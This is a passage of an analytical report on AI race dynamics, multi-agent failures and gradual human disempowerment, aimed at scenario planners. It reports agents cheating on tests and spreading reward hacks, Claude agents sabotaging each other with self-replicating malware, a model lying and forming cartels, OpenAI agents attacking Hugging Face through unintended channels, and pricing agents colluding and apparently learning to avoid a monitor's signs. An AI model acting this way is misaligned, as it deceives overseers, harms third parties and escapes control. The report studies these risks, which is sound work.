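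Both firms may race until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each suspects that the other would never stop. With very little trust, a race to disaster is the only equilibrium. With moderate trust, stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but faster detection can at first make that outcome harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

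A second paper allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, have safety research advance at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which AI can develop. Disaster becomes possible when the leading AI gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the point where AI and safety are level:

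- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing isn't.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9, for example, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its payoff, so it doesn't slow down alone.

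Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for six months before anyone notices, and *g* is one half, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Earlier disclosure of internal models would therefore help, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes things worse. The results differ because the firms here can slow down on condition that the other does, which requires seeing what the other is doing. Which result better fits a scenario depends on whether the actors will have time to react to what they learn. If a race is nearly over and neither side can change course, Armstrong and colleagues' finding is the better guide.

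Developers can have reasons to rush even without rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps advancing despite some danger, as long as the extra profit exceeds the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Merging all developers into one would remove the contest but leave the impatience.

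### When the racers are states

States differ from companies in ways that some of these models leave out. They can attack one another, no court can force them to keep a promise, and they put great weight on security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the races between the two superpowers and between companies as barely controlled, with money and physical limits as the only real constraints.

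The standard account of why states fight comes from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that states A and B dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 40 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon tries to explain why they might still fail to agree on one.

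Private information is one reason two states may fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has secretly built AI that raises its chance of winning to 80%, so it expects 70 from war and won't settle for less. B still thinks the odds are even, so it expects 40 from war and won't concede more than 60. No division satisfies both. A could announce its advantage, but it would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Proving the advantage might also destroy it. If A has a way into B's military networks, for example, demonstrating it would show B what to repair.

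Bluffing has already made one technology race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a rival's hidden progress also drove the first atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

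South Africa's secrecy had the opposite effect. The country assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't respond with programmes of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that information can either intensify or ease a race, but not how often it does each.

War can also break out when both sides know all the facts. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A will finish an AI next year that raises its chance of winning to 90%. War will then be worth 80 to A, so B can hope to keep at most 20. B expects 40 from attacking now. A would promise B 45 in return for peace, but next year nothing would make A keep that promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and an attack made for this reason is a *preventive* attack.

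B has a reason to attack only if the coming shift in power is larger than the two states' combined losses from war. Here the shift is worth 40 and the losses are 20. If A's new AI raised its chance of winning only to 65%, the shift would be worth 15, B could still hope to keep up to 45, and B would do better to wait. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous than the same change spread over several years, during which the two states could adjust their settlement step by step. In a model by Bas and Coe that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the estimated time until a rival finishes its weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the weapons programme.

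The two causes can combine. B can't see inside A's laboratories, so it may attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never close. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives. On the bargaining account, that period is dangerous because a large shift in power may be coming and nobody can prove how near it is.

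A preventive attack on an AI programme can take the form of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games, and in the version they play only once, each sabotages the other. Sabotage may seem less damaging to B than war, so a smaller shift in power would be enough to justify it. But B also has to believe that it would work. If A keeps copies of its model in several countries, destroying one data centre achieves little and may start the war that B hoped to avoid. Threats of sabotage can also serve as a deterrent.

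The historical evidence that arms races lead to war is mixed. Early studies found that rapid arming and the outbreak of war were correlated. Later studies found this link only in certain kinds of race, and one found no link for nuclear build-ups or for races between bitter rivals. A planner should include preventive attack among the scenarios, but has no good basis for assuming that races usually end that way.

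### Whether AI development is a race

Some researchers reject the premise that the AI race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon of diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, in which putting AI to use matters more than being first to a particular system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. It also argues that one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, which would mean that racing creates part of the threat used to justify it.

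The market in late 2026 fits this objection. The leading public models are about a month apart, and a company that comes second still has customers. If the runner-up can buy, copy or rebuild the same technology within months, second place may be worth nearly as much as first. In the two-developer game, that makes being careful the better choice.

But actors can race without a winner-take-all prize. In the first version of that game, second place is worth 40, yet haste still dominates. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have no finish line. They profit continuously, each earning a little more when it is ahead, and they still race if the danger is low enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also count the returns that states earn during the race.

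Actors can also race because they believe that one of them can win decisively. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that accepts this will act as if second place were worth very little, even if economists could show otherwise. The belief might be correct if AI begins to speed up its own development.

The objection to the idea of a finish line is strongest as a claim about how much the winner gains. The size of that gain matters most because a smaller prize weakens the incentive to cut corners in nearly every model here. But diffusion could also lead to shortcuts, since a government that wants to lead in using AI might rush it into hospitals, power grids and weapons before anyone has tested it there.

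## Failures among AI systems that deal with one another

AI systems that companies and governments rush into use will interact with other AI systems, and those interactions can cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, usually for a person or an organisation.

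| Failure | Agents' goals | Should they cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars swerve to the same side |
| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | Yes | Fishing fleets empty a lake they all depend on |
| Collusion | Different or the same | No | Rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

Conflict here includes fighting and any other outcome that misses a chance to make one agent better off without making another worse off. The two hasty developers in the earlier game are in conflict by this definition, because both would prefer to be careful together.

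A planner needs to know which kind of failure a scenario involves, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, better communication between agents would prevent many cases of miscoordination, but it could also make collusion easier.

### One case of each failure

Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the driving rules of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either rule works if both drivers follow it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

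The models are old and had no chance to agree on a rule beforehand. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. It could persist where agents have only a split second to act, or where nobody realises there is anything to agree on.

Conflict is harder to remove because even a highly capable agent may do better by taking more for itself. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

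More recent agents have failed in more serious ways than overfishing. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents the same codebase and told them to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Making the agents more obedient wouldn't have solved the problem, because their instructions were incompatible. Language models have also escalated simulated military crises.

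In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied collusion by putting two language models in charge of simulated firms that made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and the price of a product fell as its total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The models saw past prices, quantities and profits but couldn't message each other.

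The firms can still collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product it can make more cheaply. The study replicates an earlier experiment in which each product's price is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, the lower-cost producer of each product makes about 47 units and the other firm makes about 27. The price is about 63, and each firm earns roughly 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its own product, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800 a round.

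A firm that broke this truce by entering its rival's market could gain 200 in that round. But if the rival responded by competing again, the firm would earn about 356 less in every later round. Both firms therefore have a reason to stay out of each other's markets, even without an agreement.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules against it. A written ban in the models' instructions only reduced that to 44.4%. An automated monitor that could warn, fine and suspend firms cut it to 5.6%. But the monitor looked for much the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to score the runs, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those signs.

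Pricing programs seem to have colluded in real markets too. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted them, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. These programs were much simpler than language models, which suggests that collusion doesn't require advanced AI.

### How small faults become large ones

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to any of the three failures. One is *information asymmetry*, in which an agent knows something that others don't and can't convince them of it, as with a state that has a secret AI advantage.

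*Emergent agency* means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. The evidence for it is thin, and Hammond and colleagues give no example involving advanced AI. The closest example in Anderson's account is a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. The hackers supplied the goal, but no single agent's task revealed it.

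*Multi-agent security* concerns attacks that exploit connections between agents. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps required grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, the attack would reach a million in 20 steps and two million in 21.

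#### Network effects

Faults can also spread without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and then answer factual questions from the text. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost, on average, about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so the loss might have looked acceptable in a test of one rewrite.

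Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The designs and predictions were preregistered, or fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade code written just to get past a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

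When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because they take an "accepted" label as permission, or simply because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails. Both explanations are probably right. Agents copied the same cheat more often when Vaid changed its label to "accepted", but most copied it even when the automatic label was "rejected".

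Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Contagion explains only part of this gap. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, or about 21 per network. Because the planted cheater had only six neighbours, most of those early cheats must have arisen independently. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of copying. In one, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% among agents that already knew how the system accepted work.

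A cheat spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a way to make an unproven statement pass the automatic checker. The system put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the group then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, some by warning others or filing complaints, but they could not stop it.

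#### Selection pressures

Developers keep the agents that perform well and replace the others. If performing well means beating other agents, this selection can favour traits that developers did not intend. Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents. In a simulated business contest, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained a later model without this training.

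Customers select agents too. Suppose aggressive negotiating agents start with 1% of a market, and their numbers relative to cooperative ones grow by 20% a month because they win slightly better deals. They would make up half the market in about two years. The same pressure could slowly displace human negotiators.

The outcome also depends on the models. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Populations of Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60%. These are old models, so the ranking may no longer hold. Still, a planner shouldn't assume that all agents respond to selection the same way.

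#### Destabilising feedback

In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by repeatedly resetting their prices in response to each other. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other charges 25% more. Each rule might look sensible to its owner, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, every cycle, so a $30 book passes $24 million after 64 cycles.

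The stock market crash of May 2010 involved a similar loop. A program set its sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. It had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010).

By a rough calculation, such a loop gets out of control when each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 trades. At five trades per contract, the program sells an extra 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 contracts in the next minute for each one it sold, and the extra selling dies away. At 12 trades, it sells an extra 1.08 contracts, and the extra selling keeps growing.

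During the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon (CNNMoney, 2010). A five-second halt in futures trading helped to break the loop of programs trading with one another.

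Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators that investigated, said there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell.

#### Commitment problems

AI agents can face the same commitment problem as rival states. Software could help by carrying out promises automatically, but it could also make threats more believable and mistakes harder to reverse. The Soviet Union built a system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack disabled its leaders. It was meant to deter an attack, but it left little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm.

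Commitments can also conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each can bind itself beforehand to refuse anything less than 60. If neither does, they get 50 each. If one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they reach no deal and get nothing. An agent gains by committing whenever the chance that the other has also committed is below 20%. In equilibrium, each commits one time in five, so one negotiation in 25 fails. At a million such negotiations a day, 40,000 would fail daily.

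Each agent also has an incentive to commit first, before it learns what the other has done. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race. Human oversight may not prevent the damage. In 2003 the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it but trusted it, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

### When many agents run on one model

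Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so many agents may run on the same few models. The agents' failures can then be *correlated*, meaning that they tend to happen together. Suppose ten banks each use an agent to check payments, and each agent has a 10% chance of approving a new kind of fraud. If the agents make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten approve it is one in 10 billion. If they run on the same model and always make the same mistake, the chance is one in ten.

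Testing a single agent gives the same 10% in both cases, so it can't show which case applies to the banks. To find out, someone would have to give all ten agents the same payments and compare their mistakes.

Anderson points out that a shared environment can have a similar effect. If a widely used website or code library contains something that makes a model misbehave, many agents may start misbehaving at once, even if none had been pursuing a hidden goal. Anderson therefore recommends running a monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, preferably one from a different family.

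Mixing models from different companies is only a partial remedy. In the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. But in Vaid's experiments, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a planner shouldn't treat any company's models as immune.

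Single-agent tests also miss how others adapt to an agent. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three AI booking services in San Francisco that reserve tables their users may not need. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have been unable to dine, although every system has done its own task well. A test with a fixed list of tables wouldn't reveal this, because the restaurants in it never react.

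Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built in this way is unlikely to be cooperative. Developers have begun to train agents to work together, which weakens the prediction but doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI believes that in one of the 2026 incidents Anderson discusses, such training helped make its agents defer to one another too readily.

### Whether institutions can manage the agents

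A sceptic can reply that coordination failures among AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophe, and that societies already manage millions of self-interested people and companies. Markets recovered quickly from the 2010 flash crash, and exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Anderson also cites research that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

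The simulated markets support the sceptic too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterring collusion:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example above, colluding adds about 356 a round. If the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 1,422 to offset the gain. The study's fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round. For a firm earning 1,800, only the 100% fine would be enough on its own. Penalties can work even if the agents don't have good values, as long as they respond to incentives.

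But the monitor could see every firm's output and fine any firm, and few real institutions have that much information or power. The written ban carried no penalties and achieved very little. Timing also matters. When an honest agent warned Vaid's teams about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did when the system had already accepted the cheat.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because until recently few advanced agents dealt with one another in high-stakes settings. Incidents have already occurred. In one that Anderson describes, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and coordinated through channels that their developer hadn't intended. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. OpenAI had turned off some of its monitoring for the test, so the incident is a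 poor guide to how often this would happen in normal use.

The sceptic's argument is strongest within one country or market. An exchange could stop trading during the 2010 flash crash because it had authority over all its traders. In a multipolar world, no comparable authority could halt a clash between the cyber or military agents of rival states.

### Turning a laboratory finding into a scenario step

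A planner could use Vaid's results to write a step like this one. A company has 10,000 agents maintaining software for electricity grids. One of its safety tests contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it. An agent writes code that gets past the test, an automated check accepts it, and other agents copy the approach. Two months later, grids in several countries fail during a heatwave.

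The planner can't apply the percentages from 256 agents to 10,000, because the cheat's spread depends on who sees whose work. In the clustered networks, each agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, so a cheat can reach at most 6 new agents in the first round, 12 in the second and 18 in the third. At that rate, it takes 58 rounds to reach 10,000. If each agent has six random links, the cheat could reach them all in about six rounds. If every agent reads the same library, it could reach them all in one. If rival companies' agents also read that library, the cheat could cross company and national borders.

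The step depends on several other assumptions, which the planner should write down beside it:

- **The first cheat happens without help.** Vaid planted it in most experiments, but 33% of agents cheated in the first round of one experiment after learning that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. This assumption is fairly safe where a similar rule applies.
- **The agents run on a susceptible model.** Most of the results come from one OpenAI model.
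- **The cheating carries over to other work.** On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks that worked on a second problem, nobody cheated at all. The grid agents therefore need long memories, or many tasks with the same kind of fault.
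- **Nobody raises the alarm in time.** After three rounds, cheating reached 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% where they posted warnings.

The planner would need separate evidence for the blackout, because Vaid's experiments measured only cheating on programming problems. The planner would have to ask grid engineers whether their own tests would catch the faulty code, and whether several countries would install the same update before anyone noticed the fault.

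## Competition that gradually removes human control

Competition could lead companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI until people can no longer take back control. Unlike a war or a blackout, this disaster would have no specific date. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch described how it might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Humanity dies out in each of its stories, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

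### The Production Web

The main story, which Critch calls the Production Web, runs as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing firms turn it into software that studies a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software. Some companies replace even their chief executives.
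3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Eventually they can keep producing without any input from companies outside this network.
4. One of them builds an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the network's human workers have left with generous payouts.
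5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Since goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered.
6. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended facilities. Production uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

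Nobody in the story wants this ending, and much of what happens before the last step would look like good news at the time.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In the second version, companies automate engineering first, and the makers of an AI engineer later add an AI manager. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports instead of losing track. But some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. Shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them, so no government does it.

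A fourth version takes little more than a year. Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and the public is delighted. In the second year, three of the organisations divide up the Earth and start covering it with factories.

The variants show which details don't affect the outcome. A law protecting managers' jobs might turn the first variant into the second, but both end the same way. A planner who had written only one variant might have recommended that law. However, one author wrote all four variants and chose their endings, so they illustrate the claim that the outcome is robust but aren't evidence for it.

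### Robust agent-agnostic processes

A *robust agent-agnostic process* is a social process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because anyone who gets distracted will hurry to rejoin the others. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up.

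Such a process needs feedback to keep it on course, just as a thermostat returns a room to the same temperature no matter who opened the window. In the Production Web, competition provides that feedback. A company that automates less than its rivals either copies them or loses business to them, and in both cases the automated share of the economy grows.

Wars can have this structure too. In another of Critch's stories, two countries watch each other's weapons and threaten to annihilate any attacker. One country's detection system malfunctions and raises a false alarm. If machines control the response, they retaliate at once. Adding human operators doesn't prevent the war, because they receive the same false alarm and follow their orders. More reliable sensors would make the war less likely, but the danger would remain because both countries still rely on threats to deter threats.

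Changing the conditions under which all the companies compete might achieve more than aligning or shutting down one company's AI, just as persuading a whole group of walkers to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one of them to skip the restaurant. Critch wants both AI systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside and a reduction in competitive pressure. How much pressure would be tolerable is an open question. Some of these competitive processes could also be useful, such as a market in which firms compete to supply better regulation.

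The concept is easy to overuse because almost any trend can look unstoppable in a story. A planner who uses it should be able to identify the feedback that drives the trend and estimate its strength. For the Production Web, that means estimating how quickly a company would fall behind its competitors if it kept people in charge.

### The dispute with Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the Production Web in a long exchange with Critch. They agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and reinvest as much as possible, but disagreed about why this would hurt the companies' owners.

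**Would an aligned company stop serving its shareholders?** Christiano pointed out that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for what its shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories. On this view, the scenario could only happen if the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

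Critch replied with an account of how a board loses control. At first the board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that skip them win more business. So the board tells the AI to act without meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would like the others to stop skipping meetings, but none can get them to agree.

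Christiano considered an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants to be a clear case of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the owners' intentions and the losses compound, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million, assuming nobody corrects the drift. An AI that noticed and repaired its own errors would avoid the problem, but Critch doubted that developers could count on this.

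Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Another participant suggested that the rest may depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the boards are giving up an easy safeguard under pressure. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

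**How much does it cost to preserve human values?** Very little, according to Christiano. Suppose people on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss, of about 31%. The general formula is

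share kept = *G*^(−*c*)

where *G* is how many times larger the economy becomes and *c* is the fraction of its growth rate that the careful party gives up. With *G* at 10,000, the results are:

| Growth rate given up | Share kept |
|---|---|
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 1% |

Critch accepted that supporting humans would be only a small disadvantage in the long run but expected a much larger one early on. Spending a little more on people reduces growth by a few per cent. Waiting for people to approve decisions could reduce it far more if rivals' AI systems negotiate in seconds. The table shows a careful company surviving comfortably in the first row and almost vanishing in the last. Neither Critch nor Christiano had measurements to show which row is realistic.

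Critch sees the failure to agree to slow down as the central problem. He gives the hypothetical example of two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture that cares only about efficiency gains influence and makes that society more productive. The change is too subtle to prompt negotiations. By the time the second society feels threatened, the first society's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture, so the second encourages one of its own. The two subcultures then cooperate better than the societies do, because "produce more" is a simpler basis for a deal than "safeguard human values".

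Christiano asked for a concrete example of that cooperation, and asked why American and Chinese widget makers would work together better than America and China. He argued that an American company that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold it, and that selling it would also benefit America. Critch answered that the parts of an institution that are best at making deals tend to grow, and that competition selects them for speed and simplicity rather than concern for people. His answer describes a possible mechanism but doesn't give the concrete example Christiano asked for.

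Other participants doubted that the bargaining would fail if the AI systems were aligned. One argued that people could ask such systems to design the cooperation. An AI chief executive that foresaw the disaster would warn its board and propose a deal to the other companies, whose AI systems would be reaching the same conclusion. This reply is strong if the AI systems are still free to make deals, but weaker if they have already bound themselves to incompatible commitments or if their boards have told them never to slow down.

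Another participant argued that a handful of powerful states could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that the alternative was death. Critch was less confident. In 2021, his personal estimate was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control of technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

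To win the argument, Critch would have to trace the decisions of one well-aligned company to the point where it stops serving its owners, and show that dropping oversight makes companies much faster. Christiano would have to show that alignment can last without frequent human checks, and that it will be cheap by the time companies automate their management. He would also have to explain how people who own no shares would benefit, since a company can be perfectly loyal to its shareholders without helping anyone else. Christiano mentioned taxes, which already transfer much more wealth than the few per cent at stake in the savings example. But countries that relax regulation to attract automated companies, as in the third version of the story, might cut taxes for the same reason.

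The two disagree less in practice than their long exchange suggests. Critch agreed that the story would be much less plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination, and they mainly disagreed about where an additional researcher would do more good. A planner can avoid taking sides by writing one version of the story in which all the AIs serve their owners well and another in which they don't, then checking which measures help in both.

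### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. People lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments become efficient, AI-run bureaucracies with little need for voters. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since people without economic power have less influence over politics.

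This partly answers Christiano's question, because people can lose their leverage without any AI chief executive betraying its shareholders. But if citizens had loyal AI advisers, the advisers could warn them while they still had votes and wages to bargain with.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them and include only feedback that makes things worse.

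Workers have resisted automation before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opposition to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and a strike by American screenwriters. The workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and radicals who want to stop it.

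The conflict could come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a point at which the expectation of transformative AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. If many people believed that AI would disempower humanity, their response could then prevent it.

These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will work. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A failed revolt can also strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether armies and police forces still need large numbers of humans, who might refuse orders, when the protests come. A planner could add the date when that need ends to any scenario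 of gradual decline.

Jedlička's other main complaint is that gradual scenarios assume events will follow much the same course everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control of companies and public debate. Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. An 1846 British law settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and choices about whether to publish AI models' weights could have similarly lasting effects.

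One reply comes from the third version of the Production Web, in which strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. But falling behind could take a long time. By the formula above, a bloc that gave up 10% of its growth rate would still have 79% of its original share after the world economy had grown tenfold. The bloc might then have decades to set an example or form an alliance, unless AI made growth extremely fast or a richer rival used force.

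Neither side has shown that its version is more likely. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before sudden unrest interrupts them, and offers no systematic way to turn these social forces into scenarios. A planner writing a gradual scenario should at least include the possibility of organised opposition and explain why it succeeds or fails.

### When separate harms worsen one another

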